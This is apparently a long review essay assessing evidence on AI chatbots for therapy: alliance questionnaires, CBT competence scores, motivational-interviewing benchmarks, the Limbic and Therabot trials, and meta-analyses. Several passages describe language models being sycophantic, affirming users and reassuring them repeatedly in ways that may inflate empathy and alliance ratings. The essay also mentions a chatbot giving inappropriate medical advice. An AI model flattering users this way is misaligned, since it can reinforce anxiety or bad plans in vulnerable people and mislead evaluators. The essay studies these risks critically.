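Researchers who study relationships that last longer than one message mostly borrow questionnaires from human therapy. The most common is the short Working Alliance Inventory, which *CARE* (2026) describes. It has 12 statements, four each about goals, tasks and the bond. Clients rate how often each statement is true, from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"). For a chatbot, researchers just replace the word "therapist" with the chatbot's name.

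*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) measured users' alliance with Clare, a chatbot that people could text or phone. Clare ran on a fine-tuned Llama model, and the data come from November 2023 to April 2024. A few days after starting, users gave it an average alliance score of 3.76, above the 3.45 threshold for a high alliance. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a chatbot called Ash, cites several papers on other chatbots, including the Therabot trial, that found alliance scores comparable to those for human therapists.

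Equal scores may not mean equal relationships, because the questionnaire's statements can mean something different when the helper is a machine. A client who agrees that "My therapist and I respect each other" is probably describing what another person thinks of them, while a user who agrees that "Clare and I respect each other" may only mean that Clare has never been rude. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (2026) defends its use of the questionnaire by citing evidence that it is reliable and measures three separate things, but that evidence comes from human therapy. People may also expect less from software than from a therapist, in which case a 4 for the software could reflect a weaker bond than a 4 for the therapist.

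The respondents also differ. Clare's users had signed up for a chatbot, and many said they wanted to avoid the embarrassment of face-to-face therapy, so they might have rated a human therapist lower than most clients do.

A high score also didn't mean people stayed. Of 348 people who actively used Clare, 53 met the study's criteria for use and completed questionnaires at four weeks, and only 21 (6%) did at eight weeks. Some of the others may have kept using Clare without filling in the questionnaires, but calls and messages peaked in the first week. Among those who remained at four weeks, life satisfaction had risen, but loneliness had not fallen and may have increased slightly. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether Clare contributed to either change.

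Herbener, Klincewicz and Damholdt (2024), in *A narrative review of the active ingredients in psychotherapy*, examined 17 studies relevant to how therapy chatbots might work, and left open whether people can form affectionate bonds with machines. Researchers would learn more by checking whether a high score predicts the same outcomes for a chatbot as for a therapist, such as staying in treatment and recovering, than by comparing average scores.

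### Goals, tasks and expectations

Users may not need much of a bond with an AI if it helps them do what they came to do. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI systems for mental health. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), a positive view of the AI was strongly associated with agreement on tasks (0.93) and goals (0.79), but only weakly with the strength of the bond (0.12). Posts that combined a strong bond with a negative view often described addiction or emotional dependence.

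The first two figures may be inflated, because the researchers judged both the alliance and the writer's opinion from the same posts, and someone who is pleased with an AI will naturally say it did what they wanted. The low figure for the bond is more informative, because the same bias should have raised it. Many of these users seem to have valued the AI more as a tool than as a companion.

Agreement on goals and tasks is probably the easiest part of the alliance for an AI to supply. The AI can ask what the user wants, suggest an exercise, explain why it might help, and offer another if the user dislikes it.

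It may be harder for an AI to make people expect to get better. Patients' beliefs about a treatment can strongly affect how well it works. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which all the patients took the same antidepressant. Half of those who knew what it was responded, compared with 14% of those who thought it was a placebo. Clients are also more open to influence from someone they see as expert and trustworthy. Therapists have some of that trust before the first session because of their profession, but a chatbot has to overcome the credibility gap that Herbener and Damholdt describe.

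This disadvantage might not last. Attitudes to AI can change, and people who choose to use a chatbot probably trust it more than the average survey participant. Language models are also good at writing the convincing explanations that therapy needs under the contextual model.

### Disagreeing and making up

A good therapist sometimes says things that the client doesn't want to hear. Lamm's clinicians thought the AI did too little of this. Thirty of the 54 added written comments, which described the AI's replies as polished but generic, and at times so empathetic that they failed to challenge the patient. For example, a patient who avoids exercise for fear of symptoms may need a push as well as sympathy, and some clinicians worried that the AI's advice would reinforce avoidance. They thought the psychologists balanced empathy and challenge better.

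The helpfulness scores barely reflect this criticism. People with complaints may have been more likely to leave comments, or a single question about helpfulness may have been too crude to detect the problem. The researchers had also told the model to be professional, empathetic and helpful, which doesn't clearly encourage disagreement. It might have disagreed more with different instructions.

Still, language models tend to affirm what users feel and do, which researchers call sycophancy. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) suggests that this may be part of their appeal. If so, it weakens much of the evidence that AI can supply a good relationship, because most of it consists of ratings by users and onlookers. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) measured the alliance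 with four questions, including how much users felt understood and how much the session focused on what they wanted to talk about. A chatbot that went along with everything could score very well on both.

A 15-year-old kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK after his chemistry test. A chatbot that reassured him every time would give him what he wanted. A therapist might at some point have stopped reassuring him and asked what he thought would happen if he failed. He might have rated that conversation lower but benefited more from it.

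Constant agreement also undermines the comfort that an AI gives. Herbener and Damholdt's argument about self-worth would apply here even if the machine had a mind. If it praises everybody's plans, its praise gives no one a reason to think better of their own. (It can also be dangerous when the plan is a bad one.)

Honest disagreement sometimes leads to a falling-out. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI therapists, uses the standard term *rupture* for a moment of tension or misunderstanding between client and therapist. A rupture can derail therapy, but it can also help. If a client says a remark hurt them and the therapist takes it seriously, the client may learn that a relationship can survive a quarrel.

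Published tests of whether an AI can repair a rupture are hard to find. A chatbot can apologise at once and without getting defensive, which many people fail to do. But if it gives in whenever the client is annoyed, the client may learn only that complaining works. The client also has less reason to attempt a repair with a chatbot, because they can close the app, whereas someone who is angry with a therapist has an appointment next week and may feel they owe an explanation. Some of the people who stopped using Clare may have quit because they were angry with it, and the later alliance scores come only from those who stayed.

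## Can an AI carry out the techniques?

Technique should be easier to check than a relationship, because therapists have written down what they are supposed to do. CBT has detailed manuals and, since 1980, a standard scale for scoring how well a therapist delivers it. Researchers have recently begun to score chatbots on that scale.

### How a session gets a score

Trained raters use the Cognitive Therapy Scale, also known as the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, to give a session a *competence rating*, a score for how skilfully the therapist carried out the therapy. They usually work from an audio or video recording. They score 11 items from 0 to 6, where 3 means satisfactory, 4 good and 6 excellent. The items cover both general skills, such as warmth and understanding, and CBT skills, such as choosing a suitable technique and leading clients to question a belief for themselves. The maximum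 total is 66 and the usual pass mark is 40, an average of 3.6 per item.

The first item in the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) is the agenda. A therapist who sets no agenda gets 0, and one who sets a vague or incomplete agenda gets 2. To get a 4, the therapist must agree with the patient on an agenda that names specific problems, such as anxiety at work. To get a 6, the therapist must also set priorities, fit the agenda to the time available and then follow it.

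A chatbot could do well on that item by working through a checklist. Other items need more judgement from the rater, and raters find it hard to rate them separately. Young and Beck (1980) warned in the *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* of a "halo effect", in which a rater who thinks the therapist is good gives high marks for everything. They called it the most serious problem they had observed in raters.

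Experts also disagree. In *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018) examined why such ratings have low reliability. They asked experts to judge specific actions by six therapists in a session. Experts whose judgements departed from the consensus also gave more discrepant competence ratings. A gap of a few points between two studies may therefore come from the raters rather than the therapists.

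Not every professional passes. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 22 of 29 therapists at two Stockholm clinics passed, based on a 45-minute role-play with an actor as the patient. The researchers also used a revised scale with an easier pass mark of 36 out of 72, or 50% of the maximum, compared with 61% on the original scale.

### A chatbot against the human average

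For *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026), Arthur Herbener and colleagues gave 65 university students one session of CBT each with a chatbot. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. The students had problems such as perfectionism, presentation anxiety or occasional worrying. Each came in person and typed for 30 minutes, and sessions averaged 49 messages. A second language model tracked the time and the conversation, and steered the chatbot from building rapport to making sense of the problem, then to a technique, and finally to a polite ending. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts.

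The researchers pooled 18 studies that had scored human therapists on the same scale. The humans averaged 40.3, and the chatbot averaged 38.1 after an adjustment. The chatbot reached the pass mark in 30 of its 65 sessions. The average human only just passed, so if human scores were spread evenly around 40.3, nearly half of the human sessions would have failed too.

The gap between the chatbot and the humans was statistically significant, with an effect size of −0.30. Against the six high-quality human studies, it shrank to −0.08 and was no longer significant. The gap in those six studies could still be as large as in the full set, because the published p-value of 0.506 implies a confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.16.

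The chatbot outperformed human therapists by 0.52 when compared with five studies of medium quality. The overall result still favoured humans, so therapists in the remaining studies must have received much higher ratings. Those therapists may have been better, or their raters may have been more generous. The chatbot's relative performance therefore depends heavily on which human studies are used for comparison.

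On individual items, the chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as expressing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse on the techniques particular to CBT. It often failed to identify the beliefs behind a problem, help students reach their own conclusions, or adapt a technique to the person. For example, the standard advice to practise more could make things worse for a perfectionist who dreads presentations, because they may already rehearse too much.

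The result fits the complaint from Lamm's clinicians that AI replies were polished and generic, though it would surprise anyone who thinks software is good at procedures and bad at warmth. A halo effect is unlikely to explain it, because that would have pulled the two sets of scores closer together.

The chatbot's scores also varied a great deal from one session to the next, which surprised Herbener. They may have varied because the chatbot had to respond to 65 different people, though one might expect a program to be more consistent than a person.

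The study has several weaknesses, which could have skewed the comparison in different directions. The raters knew they were scoring a machine, which could have made them harsher or more lenient. They read transcripts, although the scale was designed for recordings, where raters can hear tone of voice. The sessions lasted half an hour, which is short for CBT and may have lowered the chatbot's scores. But the researchers excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosis, so the chatbot probably had easier clients than many of the human therapists. Raters are supposed to allow for how difficult a patient is, but this is hard to do across studies. The human scores came from earlier research, so no rater compared the chatbot and a therapist under the same conditions.

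Herbener also told Dolan that chatbots may need new kinds of assessment that account for sycophancy, which could score highly for empathy on a scale designed for human therapists.

### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are unsure about changing a habit, such as drinking. The counsellor avoids arguing and tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change. One of the main tools is the *reflection*, in which the counsellor restates what the client has just said. A simple reflection more or less repeats it, and a complex one adds some meaning. Raters can count reflections and questions, which makes the method easier to score than most.

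Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, tested ten models at a hospital in India, using two sets of conversations. The first was 96 short written dialogues, for which an addiction psychiatrist had unlimited time to write the counsellor's lines as well as she could. The second was 34 real sessions with patients, in which a psychiatrist had to answer on the spot. The models wrote their own versions of the counsellor's lines, while the client's lines stayed the same.

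On the written dialogues, the best models did about as well as the psychiatrist. She still made more of the remarks that affirm the client, stress that the choice is theirs or invite them to work together, which Jha and colleagues regard as the spirit of the method. (She was also one of the two raters. The scripts were unlabelled, but she may have recognised her own lines.)

On the 34 real sessions, the models clearly outperformed the psychiatrist. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, just below the 40% threshold for fair competence.

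This probably overstates the models' skill. In one session, a man describes how his father used to gulp down neat alcohol in the morning. The psychiatrist asks whether he wanted to do that himself. He replies that he never smoked or drank until he had graduated, and was more into sports. The psychiatrist says "Okay," which gets no credit from raters. Gemini's reply at that point is a warm reflection on his conscious choice to take a different path from his father, which is what raters look for.

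But the man was answering the psychiatrist's question, and none of the three models in the published extract had asked it. They had commented on how disturbing the memory must be. The models were therefore reflecting on information that a human had drawn out. The psychiatrist's median reply was also only 7 words long, while the models' were between 27 and 46, and nobody knows what the man would have said to a counsellor who answered all his remarks at that length. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a well-timed "yeah" can help a client more than a complex reflection, though only the reflection counts towards the score.

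Models have done worse when they had to hold the whole conversation. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o talked to actors for 45 minutes. It scored 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for the relationship, below the 3 and 3.5 that count as fair. GPT-4o is an older model and had simpler instructions, so live conversation may explain only part of the difference.

Human counsellors also find the method difficult. A review of training in addiction services, which the same paper cites, found that even beginner proficiency was hard to reach. Another study followed clinicians for two and a half years and found that their skills differed widely and fluctuated despite continuing supervision. A model with a "fair" score may therefore already outscore many trained counsellors, which would put it above the typical human baseline but well short of best practice.

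### The Limbic study

In a May 2025 comparison reported in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 mental health professionals and trainees used the Cognitive Therapy Scale to score two typed sessions, one by ChatGPT and one by a human therapist. The human scored higher. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the model was GPT-3.5, which was already old. It also included only one session from each, so even with 75 raters it reveals little about how either would do in other sessions.

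Ten months later, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result, that an AI system had outscored licensed CBT therapists. Their paper, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The team works for Limbic, which sells the system.

The researchers randomly assigned 227 people to a live session with a human therapist, a general model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or one of those models with the "Limbic Layer" (software that adds clinical reasoning). Twenty-two clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. Blinding the raters and testing humans and machines under the same conditions avoids two of the biggest weaknesses in Herbener's study.

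Models with the layer scored higher than human therapists and general models on every aspect of competence, including guided discovery (leading clients to their own conclusions), where Herbener's chatbot was weak. On the Cognitive Therapy Scale, they scored on average 43% higher than the same models without the layer, and the advantage didn't depend on the underlying model. Herbener's chatbot also had a second model to guide it, so extra software doesn't guarantee a high score. Still, a test of a bare model may be a poor guide to what a developer can build with it.

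The most striking figure is harder to interpret. City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a company press release, reports that 74.3% of AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. Rollwage and colleagues attach this number to "clinician wellbeing ratings" in their own summary, so it may not refer to the competence scale. The people in the sessions rated the AI and the human therapists about equally, so they either didn't notice the difference clinicians saw in the transcripts or didn't mind it.

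Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) points out that the study had only six human therapists, and it is unclear how experienced they were. Therapists differ so much that six are a weak sample of the profession. They also had to type, which puts therapists who normally rely on voice and facial expression at a large disadvantage that a language model doesn't have. The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that Limbic's system wrote better CBT sessions than these six people did.

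Limbic's interest in the result doesn't make the figures wrong, and the blind scoring is a real safeguard. But the company chose the comparison, and a company that knows how its product will be scored can build it to score well, deliberately or not. A replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be very useful.

The paper also covers 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Of those with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The layer is most active during structured exercises, so people with high exposure had largely done more exercises, and they may have been more motivated or less ill. Some users were also seeing an NHS therapist.

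### Two AI therapies, one waiting list

In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which technique an AI uses, something session scores can't show. Of 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety, a third got four weeks of CBT from an AI assistant on their phones, a third got psychodynamic therapy from another assistant, and a third went on a waiting list.

Both assistants ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One part of the system planned the treatment, and another checked each reply against the treatment protocol before the participant saw it. The CBT assistant encouraged participants to question their thoughts and face situations they feared. The psychodynamic assistant encouraged them to notice feelings they were avoiding and recurring patterns in their relationships. Participants didn't know which therapy they were getting.

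The main measure was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. The table shows the average score of the people who completed it, with the number of people in brackets.

| Group | Before | After four weeks | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychodynamic therapy | 39.2 (34) | 31.1 (22) | 28.1 (20) |
| AI CBT | 41.4 (34) | 31.9 (24) | 27.6 (23) |
| Waiting list | 41.4 (34) | 35.7 (29) | 36.7 (31) |

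After four weeks, neither therapy was significantly better than the other or than the waiting list. The effect sizes against the waiting list were 0.43 for psychodynamic therapy and 0.18 for CBT. People on the waiting list improved by 0.54 standard deviations, an unusually large amount. Hlynsson and colleagues suspect that answering weekly questions about their anxiety led these participants to confront it, though they admit this is speculative.

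A month later, psychodynamic therapy was significantly better than the waiting list (effect size 0.65) and CBT was not (0.51). This doesn't mean that psychodynamic therapy worked better, because that group had started about 2 points lower and the published effect sizes compare scores at each time without subtracting this initial difference. Measured as change from the beginning, CBT's advantage over the waiting list was slightly larger, at 6.2 points against 5.6.

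The contextual model predicts a tie like this, but several other explanations are just as good. The trial was small, so it could easily have missed even a difference of 0.56, the advantage CBT had over psychodynamic therapy in the large analysis of social anxiety treatments. By the formula given earlier for trials of two therapies, 34 people per group are enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.68. With the 22 and 24 who answered after treatment, the difference would have to be about 0.83. A tie is also likely if neither assistant helped much in the first four weeks.

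How much the two treatments differed in practice is also unclear. To protect privacy, the app encrypted all messages on the participants' phones, so the researchers could not read or count them. Nobody could rate how competently the sessions were delivered, or check whether the CBT assistant got anyone to practise exposure, which is probably the most important ingredient for anxiety. The only clues come from the participants' comments. The CBT group praised the concrete steps, and the psychodynamic group said they understood themselves better, so the two treatments at least seem to have felt different.

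One of the trial's findings fits the trouble Herbener's chatbot had adapting to individuals. Among people who used an assistant, those with a diagnosis of ADHD or autism ended up about 6.6 points worse off than the others, after adjusting for initial anxiety. The assistants may have relied too much on users to organise themselves. But without a similar analysis of the waiting-list group, the trial can't show that the AI caused the difference.

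A better version would include several hundred people per group, let participants donate their transcripts, and have raters check whether each assistant did what it was supposed to.

### Do the scores predict who gets better?

Comparing competence ratings helps show how useful a chatbot is only if skilful sessions make patients better. Among human therapists, the link between rated competence and patient improvement is weak and possibly absent.

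Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies. They distinguished *adherence*, which is whether the therapist does what the therapy prescribes, from competence, which is how well the therapist does it. The correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed reliably from zero. The correlation for competence was higher in depression, at 0.28 across five studies, according to *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression*.

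Later analyses are a little more encouraging. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) covered 62 studies and also summarised a 2014 meta-analysis of CBT by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues.

| Source | Evidence | Correlation between competence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 17 findings, various therapies | 0.07 (not significant) |
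| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | 7 studies of CBT | 0.24 (0.38 for depression) |
| Power and colleagues, ordinary analyses | 32 samples, 4,082 patients | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues, analyses that group patients by therapist | 7 samples, 517 patients | 0.03 (not significant) |

The difference between the last two rows matters because being likeable could help a therapist get both good results, since clients trust them, and high competence ratings, since raters like them too. An ordinary analysis would credit those results to competence. Grouping patients by therapist helps separate likeability from competence, and when researchers did this, the correlation nearly vanished. But with only 517 patients, the confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so a correlation of 0.17 is still possible. Power and colleagues put more weight on studies that combined adherence and competence into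 one measure, where the correlation was 0.23 even with patients grouped by therapist, though that figure comes from three samples.

Even if the correlation of 0.17 is right and causal, the gap in Herbener's study would hardly affect outcomes, and closing it would improve them very little. The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the human average, which would predict outcomes 0.05 standard deviations worse (0.30 × 0.17). On a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 points, that is about a third of a point, or 0.7 points with the highest correlation in the table, 0.38.

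The weak correlations may partly reflect how the studies were done. Noisy ratings make any correlation look smaller. Trials also train and supervise their therapists, so few of them are bad enough for the difference to show. If that hides the link, it should be stronger in ordinary clinics, as Power and colleagues suggest. But the Stockholm study found no link in ordinary clinics. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a study of routine care in Norway, also found none, which it attributes partly to the uncertain reliability of its own scale. A Finnish team is developing another measure and, in *A process-based competence evaluation for evidence-based dissemination (PROCEED)*, expects it to detect the relationship. The project runs until 2028.

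Competence may matter mostly at the extremes. A British study by Branson and colleagues, with 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients, found no overall link between competence and outcome. But according to *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. With 43 therapists, a tenth is about four people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, competence ratings would be more useful for spotting very poor sessions than for ranking decent ones, and developers should worry more about a chatbot's worst sessions than about its average.

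The case for scoring motivational interviewing is mixed. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that counsellors who stick to the method get clients to talk more about changing, which predicts improvement. But Jha and colleagues tested their models in addiction treatment, and in the studies of addiction treatment that Power and colleagues pooled, competence correlated negatively with outcome.

These correlations all come from human therapists and may not hold for AI. A counsellor who makes many complex reflections has probably been listening closely, and the listening may be what helps. The models in the Indian study made nearly all their reflections complex, whoever the client was, so a high score is weaker evidence of understanding for them than for a human counsellor.

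## Do people who use AI support get better?

Competence ratings predict recovery poorly, so researchers also run trials that measure users' symptoms. Most of the dozens of trials so far tested scripted bots, but the most discussed one tested a language model.

### Therabot

In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had been developing since 2019. They called it the first randomised trial of a fully generative chatbot for clinical-level symptoms. The team trained Therabot on example conversations that experts wrote based on CBT.

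CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre, describes a trial of 210 adults recruited through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to receive access to Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app sent users daily prompts to chat. They could then keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

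The table shows how far average symptom scores fell in each group. The figures come from Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), which reproduces a Medscape news report. Each condition had its own questionnaire, so a drop in points for one condition can't be compared with a drop for another.

| Condition | Weeks since start | Fall with Therabot | Fall on waiting list | Difference |
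|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Depression | 8 | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
| Generalised anxiety | 4 | 2.32 | 0.13 | 2.19 |
| Generalised anxiety | 8 | 3.18 | 1.11 | 2.07 |
| Eating disorder risk | 4 | 9.83 | 1.66 | 8.17 |
| Eating disorder risk | 8 | 10.23 | 3.70 | 6.53 |

All six differences were statistically significant. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, a paper about another chatbot, reports that the effect sizes ranged from 0.63 to 0.90. For depression, the benefit was 3 to 4 points on a 27-point questionnaire, a difference most patients would probably notice.

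Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) publicized more impressive numbers, reporting that symptoms fell by 51% in depression and 31% in anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. Those figures describe the Therabot group alone. If that group's 7.93-point improvement in depression was 51% of the starting score, its users with depression started at about 15.5. People on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points, or about 27% if they started at the same level. So more than half of the Therabot group's improvement in depression would probably have happened without Therabot.

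Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health between May and September 2025, but had no control group. Even a fall of 4 points in such a study could be no more than Therabot's waiting list achieved. (Two of the four researchers also worked for a company, Slingshot AI.)

On average, Therabot's users used it on 24 days, sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. Their average alliance score was 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the usual figure for outpatient therapy. The standard deviation was large, at 1.27, so some users probably felt hardly any bond.

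The researchers and trained clinicians read all of Therabot's replies. Across 106 users, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because Therabot had said something inappropriate, such as giving medical advice. Because the trial tested a chatbot that clinicians were monitoring, a company that offers a similar chatbot without clinicians can't assume the same results. Heinz made the same point when the trial came out, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning that generative systems without clinical oversight can be dangerous for people in a crisis.

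### Did Therabot match human therapy?

Jacobson said that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers", and that Therabot might offer the equivalent of the best available treatment in less time. But nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist, so he was comparing Therabot's effect with the effects that other researchers had found for human therapy in other trials.

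Cuijpers and colleagues found that therapy for depression beats waiting lists by an average effect size of 0.95. Therabot beat its waiting list by 0.85 to 0.90. On those figures, it did about as well as therapy does in an ordinary trial with the same kind of control group.

The number is very uncertain, though. If all 210 participants had been in the depression group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2, but fewer were, so the real range is wider. Many of the human therapy trials were also poor, and these push up the average effect. Therabot's trial was better than those in some respects, but participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and people who have spent a month with an exciting new app may overstate their improvement.

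The participants also differed, because they had answered an advertisement for a chatbot study. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved, told Medscape that such people may be unusually keen on technology. He also raised the possibility of a novelty effect, since the treatment lasted only four weeks. Users still had the app at the last assessment, at eight weeks, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts once people stop using the app. Dartmouth described six hours of use as equivalent to about eight therapy sessions, but that compares only the time spent, and typing in short bursts, often when feeling bad, is a different treatment from attending appointments.

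Appelbaum also wondered how much of the difference came from the chatbot and how much from being told to wait. Studies of older computer programs offer some evidence. *Is computerised CBT really helpful for adult depression?* found an effect of 0.63 in nine comparisons with waiting lists and 0.23 in seven comparisons with usual care. That is a much larger drop than the one for human therapy, which was about a third. If Therabot followed the pattern for computerised CBT, its effect on depression against usual care would be about 0.3.

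An effect of 0.3 is also roughly what human therapy achieves against usual care, but this doesn't support the claim, because the 0.3 comes from multiplying one small trial's result by a ratio from a different kind of program. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes a meta-analysis of 18 trials that found an effect of only 0.26 on depression and also described this as similar to face-to-face therapy. Estimates for human therapy range from about 0.3 to 0.95, depending on the control group and the quality of the trials, so almost any chatbot that works at all can be said to match it.

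The trial does support the conclusion that people with these conditions, who would otherwise have waited, felt better with a supervised chatbot. That is a useful result on the available-alternative baseline. Testing Jacobson's claim would require randomly assigning people to Therabot or a therapist. The researchers call for an active control group and a comparison with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

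### The trials taken together

Most chatbots do less well than Therabot did. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the most recent large review of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. The review pooled 20 randomised trials and found an average effect on depression of 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. (Here and below, a positive number means the chatbot group did better.) The effect on anxiety was 0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero.

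The depression result is barely significant, and only under the ordinary method, which estimates how much the true effect varies between trials and then treats that estimate as exact. A stricter method accounts for the uncertainty in estimating this variation from 20 trials. It gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.46, so the average effect could be zero, though most of the interval corresponds to a benefit.

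An effect of 0.21 is small, slightly below the rough threshold of 0.24 for a difference that matters clinically. On a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 points, it is about 1.3 points. If 17% of people would respond without the chatbot, as in the control groups of the human depression trials, an effect of this size would raise that to about 23%. About 17 people would then have to use the chatbot for one more of them to respond.

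Comparing 0.21 with the 0.31 for human therapy against usual care does not show that chatbots are two-thirds as good as therapists. That conclusion would repeat the mistake in the claim about Therabot, but in the opposite direction.

The quality of the evidence is poor. Only two of the 20 trials of generative chatbots were at low risk of bias, and 14 were at high risk. The share at low risk was also only 10% among the CBT trials described earlier, but there are hundreds of CBT trials, so researchers can exclude the weak ones and still have enough left to analyse. Two chatbot trials are too few for that. Few of the chatbot trials followed people for more than three months, and few reported much about safety.

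### Why other reviews found larger effects

Other meta-analyses have been more encouraging. The paper that gives Therabot's effect sizes also cites a meta-analysis that found effects of 0.6 to 0.7 on depression and distress. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025) pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covered 39 trials, most of them with scripted bots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included only chatbots that deliver CBT. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues) analysed the two types separately.

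| Review | Type of chatbot | Trials measuring depression | Effect on depression | 95% confidence interval | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 review, in Yesil | Generative | Up to 20 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Zhang | Generative or partly generative | 8 | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.96 | 0.43 (not significant) |
| Sohn and colleagues | Mostly scripted | 38 | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.46 | 0.28 |
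| Yuan and colleagues | CBT, mostly scripted | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Du and colleagues | Scripted | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Du and colleagues | Language model | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 | 0.71 (not significant) |

Every interval in the table includes 0.21, so chance alone could account for much of the difference between these results.

The choice of trials probably matters too. Zhang excluded trials whose control group also had a chatbot. The November 2026 review seems to have included some, because it reports that generative chatbots had no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs. If two chatbots both help a little, a trial comparing them will show little difference, so including such trials lowers the average effect.

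Small positive trials may also have inflated the earlier figures. Zhang's analysis of publication bias suggested that clearly significant results were about 3.5 times as likely to be published as others. None of the 14 trials was at low risk of bias. The review gives its sample as 6,314 people, but the samples it lists for the 14 trials add up to about 2,400, so it may have counted the same person once for each outcome. Some newer trials have been disappointing, including one described in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026).

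The reviews' averages also depend on which trials they include. Zhang's trials include Therabot, but also a chatbot for practising spoken English, one that answered patients' questions about anaesthesia before surgery, and ChatGPT as an aid to explaining knee operations. The last three might make someone less anxious, but they aren't treatments for an anxiety disorder. Zhang estimated an effect of 0.77 for chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support, and almost none for those that helped with a task. This difference is very weak evidence that the relationship is what makes therapy work, because a bot that explains anaesthesia would be expected to do little for depression however warm its manner.

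The trials' results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Zhang estimates that a new chatbot's effect on depression could plausibly be anywhere from −0.51 to 1.54. The range for human therapy is similarly wide.

A more consistent finding is that chatbots seem to do less for anxiety than for depression. Only Sohn and colleagues found a significant effect on anxiety, and the two estimates above 0.4 are extremely uncertain. This may be because anxiety responds to exposure, which a chatbot can only suggest and the person has to do. Most trials don't report whether participants did any exposure.

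### Scripted or generative?

Language models hold much better conversations than scripted bots, so one would expect them to help more. The trials don't show that they do.

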